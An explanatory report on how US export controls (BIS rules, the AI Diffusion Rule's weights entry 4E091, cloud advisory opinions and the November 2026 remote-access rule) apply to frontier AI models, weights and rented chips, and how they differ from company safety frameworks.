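# Export controls on frontier AI models and their relation to company safety policies

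## How export controls and company safety policies work

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or to share such knowledge with foreign nationals at home. States have used them mostly to keep weapons, and civilian products with military uses, away from rivals. These laws now at least partly cover frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. The companies that make these models also set rules for themselves in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous abilities in a model call for which safeguards.

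Export controls and company safety policies can lead to different decisions about the same model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, an American AI company, to obtain export licences before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as The National Law Review recounted the next month. Anthropic had released both models only days earlier, so it had evidently judged them fit for release. A company can also hold back a model that no export rule would stop. Because the two systems mostly measure different things, a conflict between them doesn't by itself show that a company's policy is inadequate, or that the state was wrong to block a model without the kind of testing that companies do.

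### The American institutions

In the United States, the legal authority for export controls comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, uses it to write and enforce the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover many ordinary goods as well as "dual-use" items, which *50 U.S.C. § 4801* (2019) defines broadly as items with civilian applications that also have applications in war, terrorism, law enforcement or weapons of mass destruction.

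BIS does not have to use all the authority Congress gave it. *Part 734*, which covers the scope of the EAR, describes how far BIS has exercised that authority and expressly does not define its full extent. This leaves room for argument when officials apply old rules to a new technology.

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defence articles and services. Under *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*, performing a defence service for a foreign person is an export, even inside the United States. ITAR is also stricter than the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) about sharing controlled data with a foreigner in the United States. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, this counts under ITAR as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency, while under the EAR only the most recent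 citizenship or permanent residency counts.

### From item to licence

BIS's *Part 732* lists steps for exporters to follow in order. Five facts determine their obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

The exporter first has to establish whether the item is "subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations). An item is a commodity, software or technology, and technology means information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item. Unless an exclusion applies, the EAR cover everything located in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is now. They also cover foreign products with enough controlled American content (more than 25% of their value for most destinations, more than 10% for a few under the tightest restrictions) and certain foreign products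 made with American technology or equipment. The important exclusion for AI is publication, since information and software that anyone can obtain are mostly outside the EAR. So are the results of fundamental research. Items that another agency controls exclusively, such as munitions under ITAR, are also excluded.

An item that is subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a licence. The exporter next looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code called an ECCN. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. A D in place of the A would mean software, and an E would mean technology. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list fall into a residual class called EAR99. Exporters may classify their own items or ask BIS to do it. A company that misclassifies its own item still needs any licence that the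 correct classification requires.

Each entry on the list gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter next looks up the destination in a table called the Country Chart. If the cell for that country and any of those reasons is marked, the export needs a licence.

Even when the chart does not require a licence, the recipient or the use can. The EAR contain ten general prohibitions, three of which depend on the list and the chart. Unless the EAR provide otherwise, the other seven apply to everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. They cover dealings with people whom BIS has barred from exporting, exports to embargoed countries, and exports for forbidden uses. One of the seven forbids Americans to support certain weapons programmes and military-intelligence users without authorisation, including by providing services, even when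 no export is involved.

Many of these duties depend on what the exporter knows. BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR, defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. Sellers who see a "red flag", such as an order that makes no sense for the buyer's business, must inquire. They must not tell their sales staff to stop customers from explaining what they want the product for.

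BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing privately to one company, instead of relying on generally worded rules. The National Law Review reports that in April 2025 BIS used such a letter to require a licence for exports of Nvidia's H20 AI chip to China. The only public record of the letter was Nvidia's filing to investors.

If a licence requirement applies, the exporter checks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission in the regulations for exports that meet stated conditions. Exceptions mostly help with requirements that come from the list and the chart, and much less with the other prohibitions. If no exception applies, the exporter applies to BIS for a licence or abandons the export. If BIS intends to refuse the application, it sends the exporter a letter with the reasons, and the exporter has 45 days to persuade BIS to approve it.

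### What counts as an export

The sequence starts only if somebody exports something, and the legal definition of an export is broader than the everyday one. Under Part 734, it includes any shipment or transmission out of the United States, so emailing a file abroad counts. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer occurs when an item within a single foreign country passes to a new end user or goes to a new end use, such as when a Malaysian firm sells American servers to another firm in Malaysia.

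The EAR also cover the release of knowledge to foreign persons, even when nothing is shipped. A release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when somebody passes such material to a foreign person in speech or writing. A release inside the United States is a deemed export, which BIS treats as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if an American engineer in Ohio explains a controlled manufacturing process to a German colleague there, the explanation counts as an export to Germany.

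A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* list tourists, students, researchers and diplomats among those the rule covers. The term also includes foreign governments, and companies that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there.

Two details in these definitions are important for AI. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code (the program as people write it) but expressly excludes object code (the version that a machine runs). Sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad does not count as an export if the company uses strong end-to-end encryption, gives no third party the means to decrypt it, and does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo. But if the company knows that sharing the password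 will release the contents without a required authorisation, it needs the same authorisation to share the password as to share the contents.

### The sequence inside a company

Under a safety framework, a company first defines an ability that would worry it, such as giving someone with basic scientific training serious help towards making a biological weapon, or carrying out an entire cyberattack without a human. It then tests the model for that ability using sets of questions, simulated tasks and often specialists who try to draw out the dangerous behaviour. If the results cross the company's threshold, the policy requires a safeguard, such as tighter security around the model's files, filters that block dangerous answers, limits on who gets access, or a delay until those protections exist. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy of this general kind, with its own tiers.

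A user's nationality plays little part in a company's safety policy, and the Country Chart used in export controls does not account for how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests. The company makes the first assessment under both systems, but it can change only the thresholds it wrote for its own policy, not the export control list.

Government rules are least developed on testing. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already evaluates frontier models before release under agreements with the major companies. But he finds no published standard for which findings trigger which restrictions. Companies try to specify this in their safety frameworks, though any given company may do this well or badly.

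Hoefer also separates two tests that a government might adopt. Officials could restrict a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, or they could restrict any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else is on the market. The broader test would cover nearly every frontier model. He still thinks the argument for it is serious, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and waiting for proof that a model adds something new may mean acting too late. The broader test is also easier to administer, because officials would not need to know what every rival model can do. Companies face much the same choice when they set a threshold in their safety policies.

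### A chip, a weights file and a chat

Suppose an American supplier wants to ship advanced AI chips to a data centre in Malaysia. The chips are subject to the EAR because they are in the United States, and they are on the control list under 3A090. A server built around them is listed under 4A090. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a BIS rule of November 2026 added Malaysia and four other countries to the about 40 for which the rules already required a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for recipients with headquarters in the United States, so the supplier would next check where the recipient has its headquarters.

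Licence requirements also depend on the buyer and the use. A company headquartered in China, or a subsidiary of one, needs a licence for such chips anywhere in the world. Since 19 November 2026, the controls have also covered how data centres use the chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of what the chips can compute, added up across the centre or linked centres. A centre that takes on such customers later must get authorisation at that point, even though the chips have not moved.

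Lawyers can dispute how that new control applies in borderline cases, but the law on the shipment itself is settled at every step because a listed physical object is leaving the country.

Suppose the company sends a file of model weights to an office in London. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Sending the file transmits it out of the United States, so it fairly clearly counts as an export. If the company has already published the weights, they are presumably outside the EAR. If it has kept them secret, the hard step is classification. From January 2025 the control list had an entry, 4E091, for the weights of advanced closed models, with a worldwide licence requirement. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that created the entry, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)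 reports that the November 2026 rule removed it from the list.

Because no entry specifically covers weights, the company has to work out whether another entry covers the file or whether it belongs in EAR99. Even an EAR99 file could not lawfully go to an embargoed country or a forbidden end user without permission. The removal also leaves open whether weights are technology, as the letter E in the old code indicated, or more like object code. If they are technology, an Indian engineer who studies the file in San Francisco has received an export to India, which may or may not need a licence. The deemed-export rule would not apply to her access if weights are more like object code.

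It is harder still to identify the export in a chat session. When someone in Paris uses a model that runs on a server in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only text crosses the Atlantic. Hoefer asks whether the export would be the weights, the act of running the model, or the capability itself. The EAR's definition of an export centres on an item that somebody sends or reveals, and it has no general clause for services like the one in ITAR. BIS used to share this reading. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that selling computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the seller sends the customer no commodity, software or technology. The November 2026 rule departs from that advice for chips in data centres, and WilmerHale reads it as an apparent expansion of the authority that BIS claims under ECRA. But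 the rule is about chips, and its threshold is far above anything that one conversation would use.

If a model gives a user in Paris unpublished instructions for producing something on the control list, those instructions might count as technology, and providing them could be an export even if providing access to the model is not. If the user is instead a foreign student in Boston, nothing leaves the country. Any export would then have to be a deemed export, which requires that the student receive technology or source code, not just the use of a machine.

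## Controls on model weights

The United States has written one general control specifically for AI model weights, and never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it in January 2025, a week before the Biden administration ended, as part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, and capped how much advanced computing power buyers in most countries could import. The part on weights, entry 4E091 on the Commerce Control List, addressed the possibility that someone could buy or steal a trained model instead of training one.

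BIS singled out weights because the other parts of a model are easier to replace. Developers often publish the architecture (the design of the calculations) and the supporting code, and outsiders can sometimes reverse-engineer what isn't published. But producing comparable weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. Someone who has the weights file can also remove the developer's safeguards more easily than a customer who only queries the model on the developer's server. A single leak may be enough to defeat the controls, since anyone with the file can immediately copy it anywhere.

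### What entry 4E091 covered

The entry covered the weights, or parameters, of a model whose training took at least 10^26 operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. The total included fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model, but not collecting and preparing the data.

BIS set the threshold for controls just above the models that existed at the time. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, BIS did not believe that any existing model met the criteria when it issued the rule. Developers already stored smaller models all over the world, and foreign companies offered similar ones, so BIS thought controlling them would achieve nothing. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

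The control did not cover published weights, whatever their size. The EAR treat software or technology as published when the public can get it and redistribute it without restriction, so a model that the public may download but not redistribute might not qualify. BIS argued that open models let small research groups study safety and small firms build products such as translation tools. It judged that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

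Publishing model weights also loosened the control on closed models. A closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than a developer would need to train a model that matched the best published one on a combination of widely used benchmarks. BIS reasoned that no one would have reason to steal a weaker model when a stronger one was free. Exporters could make this comparison themselves or ask BIS for a ruling.

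The entry also exempted closed weights that a company produced by privately training a published model further, up to a limit, but accounts of the limit differ. The summary on Mondaq gives it as 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever is higher. The rule's preamble gives it as 2 × 10^25 or 25%, and bases the percentage on the number of operations needed to match the best published model. The lower figures, which the summary gives for the entry itself, would probably have applied, because the control list binds exporters and a preamble only explains it. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody had to settle which limit was correct.

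BIS relaxed the worldwide licence requirement for the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Under a licence exception, companies with headquarters in these places could receive weights there without a licence. They could also receive them in most other countries if they met security requirements, but never in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Where a licence was still needed, BIS would presume approval for partner countries and denial for everywhere else. It justified the presumption of denial by arguing that a terrorist group that obtained the weights even once could keep the model's full abilities permanently.

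The weights file in the earlier example could have been sent to the London office under the exception. Sending it to a Brazilian company in São Paulo would have required a licence that BIS expected to refuse. BIS also waived the deemed-export requirement for people employed by companies from the United States or a partner country, so an Indian engineer in San Francisco could have studied her American employer's weights without a licence.

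The control also applied to weights trained abroad on American hardware. BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule, a type of rule that brings foreign products made with American technology under the EAR. Under this rule, a data centre counted as a plant, and its controlled chips and servers counted as major components. If a French company had trained a model above the threshold on such chips in Norway, it would have had to check US law before sending its own weights to a customer in Brazil. Finishing the training on uncontrolled chips would not have exempted the weights, because the rule still applied after further training.

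### Two invented models

Developers commonly estimate training operations with a short formula:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a little shorter than a word. To make its prediction for each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

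Two hypothetical closed models, Large and Small, were both trained on 20 trillion tokens. Large has 1 trillion parameters, so its training took 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold. Small has half as many parameters, so its training took 6 × 10^25 operations, which is under the threshold.

Now suppose another company publishes a model. In the table, everyone is assumed to train equally efficiently, so matching a published model takes as many operations as its developer used.

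| Best published model | Effective threshold | Large (1.2 × 10^26) | Small (6 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None near the threshold | 10^26 | Controlled | Not controlled |
| Just above Small, at 7 × 10^25 | 10^26 | Controlled | Not controlled |
| Just above Large, at 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

Publishing a model just above Small would have no effect, because Small was never covered and the threshold could not fall below 10^26 operations. If someone published a model just above Large, the threshold would rise and Large would no longer be controlled, even though its owner had published nothing. The US government could not prevent this if the publisher was foreign and outside the reach of the EAR.

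The assumption of equal efficiency matters. Suppose a developer publishes a model as capable as Large after only 7 × 10^25 operations. A thief would then gain little from stealing Large that he couldn't download for free, so by BIS's reasoning Large should be exempt. But the exemption depended on the number of operations needed to match the published model, which would now be at most 7 × 10^25. Read literally, the rule would have kept Large under control. BIS could perhaps have avoided this result through its guidance, since elsewhere in the preamble it described the exemption as one for less powerful models.

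The allowance for further training matters only near or above the threshold. If a company takes the published model at 1.3 × 10^26 and adds 2 × 10^25 operations of its own, the total is 1.5 × 10^26. The 10% version of the allowance comes to 1.3 × 10^25, so the company has exceeded it. The 25% version comes to 3.25 × 10^25, so the new weights are exempt.

The formula counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, and many large models use a small share of theirs. If Large used 50 billion of its trillion parameters per token, its training would have taken about 6 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the first estimate and well below the threshold. A regulator therefore cannot tell from a model's total parameter count alone whether its training crossed the threshold.

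### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

BIS called the number of operations "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, reasoning that more computation tends to produce better models when the architecture stays the same. It added that better measures might appear and that it would consider them.

The best argument for the proxy is that exporters can use their own records to determine, before they send the file, whether a model is controlled. Developers set a compute budget before training begins, so they know early on whether they will cross the threshold. The results of tests for dangerous abilities are less stable because they depend on how skilfully the testers prompt the model and which tools they give it. A model that fails a test may pass it two months later, after somebody finds a better method. Laboratories should also roughly agree on a count of operations, even when they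 honestly disagree about whether a model could help to make a weapon. The threshold also excludes nearly all AI developers, because so few can afford a training run of that size.

This is a good argument for using compute to decide which models to examine more closely. It is a weaker defence of 4E091, under which exceeding the compute threshold led directly to a presumption of denial for most of the world. A model's capabilities mattered only when it was compared with published models, and that comparison used general benchmarks. A closed model that was much better at designing pathogens could therefore have been exempt from the controls because a published model did well on mathematics and coding.

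The most serious objection is that the link between compute and ability keeps changing. BIS's claim about performance assumed a fixed architecture, yet in the same preamble BIS credits closed developers with private algorithmic advances that get more ability out of the same computing resources. If such advances halved the operations needed each year (an invented rate, for illustration), a model equal to Large would take 6 × 10^25 operations after one year and 1.5 × 10^25 after three. Developers could then train models with the ability that worried BIS while staying well below the 10^26 threshold. BIS could have lowered the threshold, but the rule would then have covered many harmless models trained by less efficient methods.

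Developers can also make a capable model without a large number of training operations. One way is to train a small model on text that a larger one has written, which gives the small model some of the larger one's abilities. Because 4E091 did not count the collection and preparation of data, the computing used to write that text arguably would not have counted either. Developers can also let a finished model reason for longer, which improves its answers without adding to the training total.

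A single compute threshold works even less well for specialised models. BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that could help non-experts make weapons. Because such models need less computing, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for models in general but only 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Entry 4E091 used only the higher threshold, so it would have missed a dangerous biological model of modest size but covered a very large weather-forecasting model.

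On balance, counting training operations works as a first filter for general-purpose models, provided that somebody revises the threshold often and assesses the models' abilities afterwards. As the only test for an export licence, the count was crude and would have become cruder each year.

### How the rule ended

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would tell its enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). Morrison Foerster notes that industry and allied governments had protested against the rule. The chip quotas affected them most at the time, since hardly anyone yet had weights that 4E091 would cover.

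The announcement did not repeal the regulation, and 4E091 stayed on the control list for another 18 months. When the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the United States still formally had a licensing rule for advanced weights but had publicly promised not to enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear throughout this period which parts of the rule still applied, because some of them had put older BIS guidance into law.

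The AI Diffusion Rule formally ended on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The document rescinds the regulations that implemented the rule and states that it "has never been enforced". (It uses "Super Intelligence" where older rules have "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term.) According to Holland & Knight, BIS removed 4E091 along with the foreign direct product rule for weights and the licence exception for partner countries. Morrison Foerster point out that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the corresponding rule for advanced chips. A chip made in Taiwan with American technology can therefore still be subject to US law anywhere in the world, while weights that a foreign company trains on that chip mostly are not.

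### What controls a transfer of weights now

BIS did not replace 4E091 with another control on weights. According to the November rule's summary, the new restrictions all concern advanced chips. They make it harder to train or run a model, but they do not require a licence for model weights.

Closed weights that fit no other entry are EAR99 items, so apart from embargoes, whether they need a licence depends only on who receives them and how they will be used. The exporter needs a licence if the recipient is on BIS's Entity List of restricted foreign parties. It also needs one if it knows that the recipient will use the weights for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for certain missiles, or that the recipient is a military-intelligence body in a country such as China or Russia.

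The owner of Large could apparently send the weights without a licence to an ordinary software company in Shanghai that is on no restricted list, provided the weights are EAR99 and the owner has no reason to suspect a forbidden use. Oddly, the advanced chips to run the model would need a licence. Under 4E091, the weights would have needed one too, and BIS would have presumed denial.

The rules on forbidden uses do not fill this gap very well. They work best when the product or the buyer makes the purpose clear, as when a missile factory orders a guidance component. A general-purpose model can both write marketing copy and help plan a cyberattack, and the exporter may know only about the marketing. The buyer can also copy the file and pass it on. That would be a reexport or a transfer that might need a licence, but BIS would have great difficulty detecting it.

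Companies still have strong reasons not to send their best weights to outsiders, since the weights are among their most valuable property. BIS can also require a licence by writing to a particular company, as it did with Nvidia for the H20 chip. But the United States has no public rule specifying in advance, for all developers, which weights need an export licence.

### A temporary listing for a model

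BIS can write such a rule quickly by using 0Y521, a category it created in 2012 for items that appear nowhere else on the control list. The Y stands for the letter that fits the item, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. To add an item, BIS needs the agreement of the Defense and State Departments. It must also find that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify the control.

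A listing lasts for one year. BIS can renew it twice, for a year each time, if the US government has proposed a matching control to the international group that deals with that kind of item. Officials must therefore find the item a permanent place on the list, persuade other countries to adopt the control, or in most cases let it lapse.

In January 2020, BIS used the category for software that analyses satellite imagery. The software let a user mark objects such as vehicles in images taken from above, and trained a neural network to find similar objects in new images. BIS listed it as 0D521 and required a licence for every destination except Canada. The control took effect on the day of publication, and BIS accepted public comments afterwards. It renewed the listing in 2021 and 2022.

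BIS could list the weights of a frontier model in the same way, which would have advantages over a private letter. Every company could check its own models against the entry, competitors with similar models would face the same requirement, and the control would expire unless officials acted to keep it.

The item would be hard to define. BIS defined the imagery software narrowly, by the task it was specially designed to do and a short list of technical features. A general-purpose model can find software vulnerabilities or explain how to grow a pathogen because it has learned a great deal about programming or biology, not because anyone specially designed it to do so. An entry for weights would therefore need a different criterion. BIS could name particular models, but it would have to amend the entry for each new release. It could return to a compute threshold, which would have the same faults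 as 4E091, or set a threshold for measured abilities, which would require the government to decide which tests count and what score is too high.

A temporary listing would also have the same limits as 4E091. Published weights are not subject to the EAR, so BIS could not control them by listing them. A listing for weights would also restrict sending the file, but not using the model on the developer's servers. BIS expressly imposed no new restrictions on that use in the AI Diffusion Rule.

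## Whether remote access to a model is an export

BIS did not restrict access to hosted models in the AI Diffusion Rule, consistent with its advice since 2009 that selling computing capacity is a service, not an export. In November 2026, BIS partly abandoned this position for large amounts of computing power in data centres abroad, though lawyers doubt that it could do so without new legislation. The change mostly affects companies that rent chips, and affects people who use a finished model much less.

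### A question from Paris

When a user in Paris queries a closed model on a server in Virginia, her browser first loads the chat page, so a little software leaves the United States. Because anyone can load that page, the software normally counts as published and falls outside the EAR. If the developer instead sent her unpublished software or a confidential manual so that she could connect, it would have to check whether those items needed a licence.

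A question sent from abroad to a model in Virginia is not a US export, whatever it contains, because the information is coming into the United States. But an American engineer who pastes controlled drawings into a chat with a model in Ireland has exported technology to Ireland, and he is normally responsible for the export.

The server in Virginia then calculates an answer. The weights and the chips stay where they are, so the only thing this step could export to her is the use of the model, which is not a commodity, software or technology.

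Finally, the answer travels to Paris. Like any other text sent abroad, it needs a licence only if it contains controlled technology.

The developer might also keep a copy of the model in Frankfurt to serve European users faster. It exports the weights when it sends them to Germany, but it does not export them again each time someone queries the Frankfurt copy.

### What BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014

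BIS explained most of these answers in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering companies' questions about how the rules apply to them. The first concerned providers that let customers store data or run programs on the provider's machines. BIS (2009) concluded that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

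Under an exception that BIS added, Americans still need a licence to provide cloud computing that they know will directly help to make chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or missiles in certain countries. An AI developer that knows a customer is using its model to design a nerve agent therefore can't avoid this requirement by arguing that it exported nothing. The Treasury Department's sanctions may also prohibit services to particular countries or people.

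The 2009 opinion also considered who exports the results of a calculation. Under the EAR, the exporter is a person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control the sending, and that authority belongs to a party that gets the main benefit from the transaction. A foreign customer who downloads results gets the main benefit but cannot be the exporter, because she is not in the United States. BIS said the provider is not the exporter either, unless it acts as her agent. Read literally, this leaves some transmissions with no exporter.

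An American customer has less protection. Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) gives the example of an American company that puts controlled data on an American cloud, from which someone in India downloads it. The law firm expected the government to hold the customer responsible, not the cloud provider.

In January 2011, BIS decided that cloud providers did not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data. It reasoned that the provider was not the exporter of the data, so it could not be a "deemed" exporter either. Nixon Peabody thought this conflicted with the concept of a deemed export, which is meant to cover disclosures inside the United States where nobody has shipped anything. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) concluded that BIS had battled cloud computing twice with "no clear victor".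 The 2011 reasoning would not help an AI developer that shows its own weights to a foreign engineer, because the weights are not a customer's data.

The third opinion covers the situation closest to a hosted model. A company asked about online stores where customers use an application on the seller's server without downloading it. BIS replied in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so nobody exports the software. It said that certain foreign governments could use some encryption software on an American server without a licence, even though one would have been needed if they had downloaded it. It also said that technology might still be exported "in this context", but did not explain when.

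DeButts (2014), a lawyer, wrote that the third opinion completed the guidance on how companies could legally provide cloud services across borders without export authorisation. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) summarises the conditions: foreign users must be unable to download the software, must not receive any code or licence key, and must not receive controlled technology. An ordinary chat meets the first two conditions, and usually the third.

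The opinions are limited authority for AI companies. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. The provider in that case could not see what its customers were running, whereas an AI developer supplies the program and can usually read the conversation. A model's answers also contain knowledge that the customer did not supply. But these differences matter mainly for determining whether the answer contains controlled technology and what the developer knows about the customer's purpose. They do not make using the weights a transfer of the weights. BIS's online *Advisory Opinions* list still included all three letters in May 2026, a month before the Commerce Department restricted foreign use of Anthropic's models.

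### The Remote Access Security Act

The advice created an obvious way around the chip controls, because a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy advanced chips could apparently rent time on them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips. Some of those chips were probably smuggled onwards, but renting them out achieved much the same result. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traced the gap to BIS's position that cloud services are not subject to the EAR and that the customer is the exporter.

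The Remote Access Security Act is a bill to close this gap. According to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, it would let the US government regulate access to cloud computing similarly to hardware exports. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by 17 November. It will lapse if it does not pass both chambers before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

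WilmerHale quotes Congress's description of the bill as expanding authority under ECRA to cover remote access to "technologies, including AI chips". That wording includes more than chips, so if Congress enacted it in that form, BIS could try to apply it to a hosted model. It would first have to show that the model is an item under its jurisdiction.

BIS supported the bill, and according to WilmerHale it apparently thought it needed a statutory change before it could regulate remote access. Together with the 2009 opinion, this is fairly good evidence of what BIS believed about its own powers, but weaker evidence of what ECRA means, because a court would start with the statute's words. Agencies also sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they think they already have, because a clear statute is easier to defend in court.

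Two members of the House proposed a milder measure in June 2026. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that their Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The sponsors said that existing controls restricted chip sales but did not adequately address renting chips, including from US-based providers.

### The November 2026 rule

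BIS acted before the Senate did, issuing an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale take this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it.

The rule's main provision, the new § 744.24 of the EAR, requires suppliers to get a licence before knowingly sending advanced chips or servers to data centres abroad that serve companies from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Below, "restricted company" means a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in such a place. The requirement applies when restricted companies get access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". No licence exceptions apply unless BIS provides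 one, and BIS decides applications case by case.

The formula for TPP, or total processing performance, is:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × length of each number in bits

An Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies have used widely since 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 of these chips exceed the threshold. Newer chips are faster. By the National Law Review's calculation, 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips or four cabinets of its GB300 system would be enough.

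This is a small amount of computing power by the standards of frontier AI. A cluster of 758 H100s running at 40% of its top speed on 16-bit numbers would need roughly ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS will therefore require licences for many data centres that could not train a frontier model in a useful time but could train smaller models or run large ones for many users. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold.

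TPP measures how fast the chips are, regardless of how long a customer uses them. On its face, the rule covers a restricted company that rents 800 H100s for a week, but not one that rents 700 for three years.

Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between buildings, because BIS adds up the access across "linked data centres". These share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital connection between them is enough. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta, and the operator runs both sites as a single system, the total exceeds the threshold. WilmerHale's account of the calculation suggests that BIS also combines the access of different restricted companies, so four Chinese start-ups with 200 H100s each would probably count together.

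The rule also covers arrangements through an intermediary. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or provides models to that company. Without this provision, a Singaporean firm could rent the chips, train a model to a Chinese client's specifications and deliver it to the client.

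Before suppliers ship, BIS expects them to obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier first resolves the doubt. A supplier that ships without a licence must also warn the recipient that changing to such a use later needs authorisation.

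Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. According to Morrison Foerster, those that do not get one will "face future export restrictions".

BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content. The system must do nothing else, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates new text, images, video or software does not qualify, so the exception does not cover chatbots. Katten also found that the rule's preamble contradicts the exception by giving operators serving recommender systems only 90 days before they too need a licence. The firm advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

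BIS also has an "is informed" power for data centres. It can tell a company, privately or by amending the EAR, that the company needs a licence for specified items because there is an unacceptable risk that they will end up in the restricted use. BIS can use this power against suppliers that the general rule wouldn't cover, such as one that doesn't know its customer's plans. The risk must still concern advanced computing items and a data centre, so the power would be a poor basis for restricting a chatbot.

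### Renting chips and using a model

A customer who rents chips decides what to run on them. She can train a model from scratch, remove the safeguards from a published one, or forecast the weather. A customer who uses a finished model on its developer's servers can only send it requests. The developer can monitor or refuse those requests or close her account, and she does not get a model of her own. Both customers use an American computer remotely, but § 744.24 mainly concerns the one who rents chips.

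The table shows how the new section would apply to some hypothetical arrangements if the chips abroad are subject to the EAR. It does not cover other rules.

| Arrangement | Does § 744.24 apply? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 800 H100s in Malaysia to train its own model | Yes |
| A Singaporean company rents the same chips to train a model for a Chinese company | Yes |
| A Chinese company rents 800 H100s in Virginia | No |
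| A Chinese company uses an American model that runs in Virginia | No |
| A Chinese company uses an American model that runs in Malaysia | Possibly |

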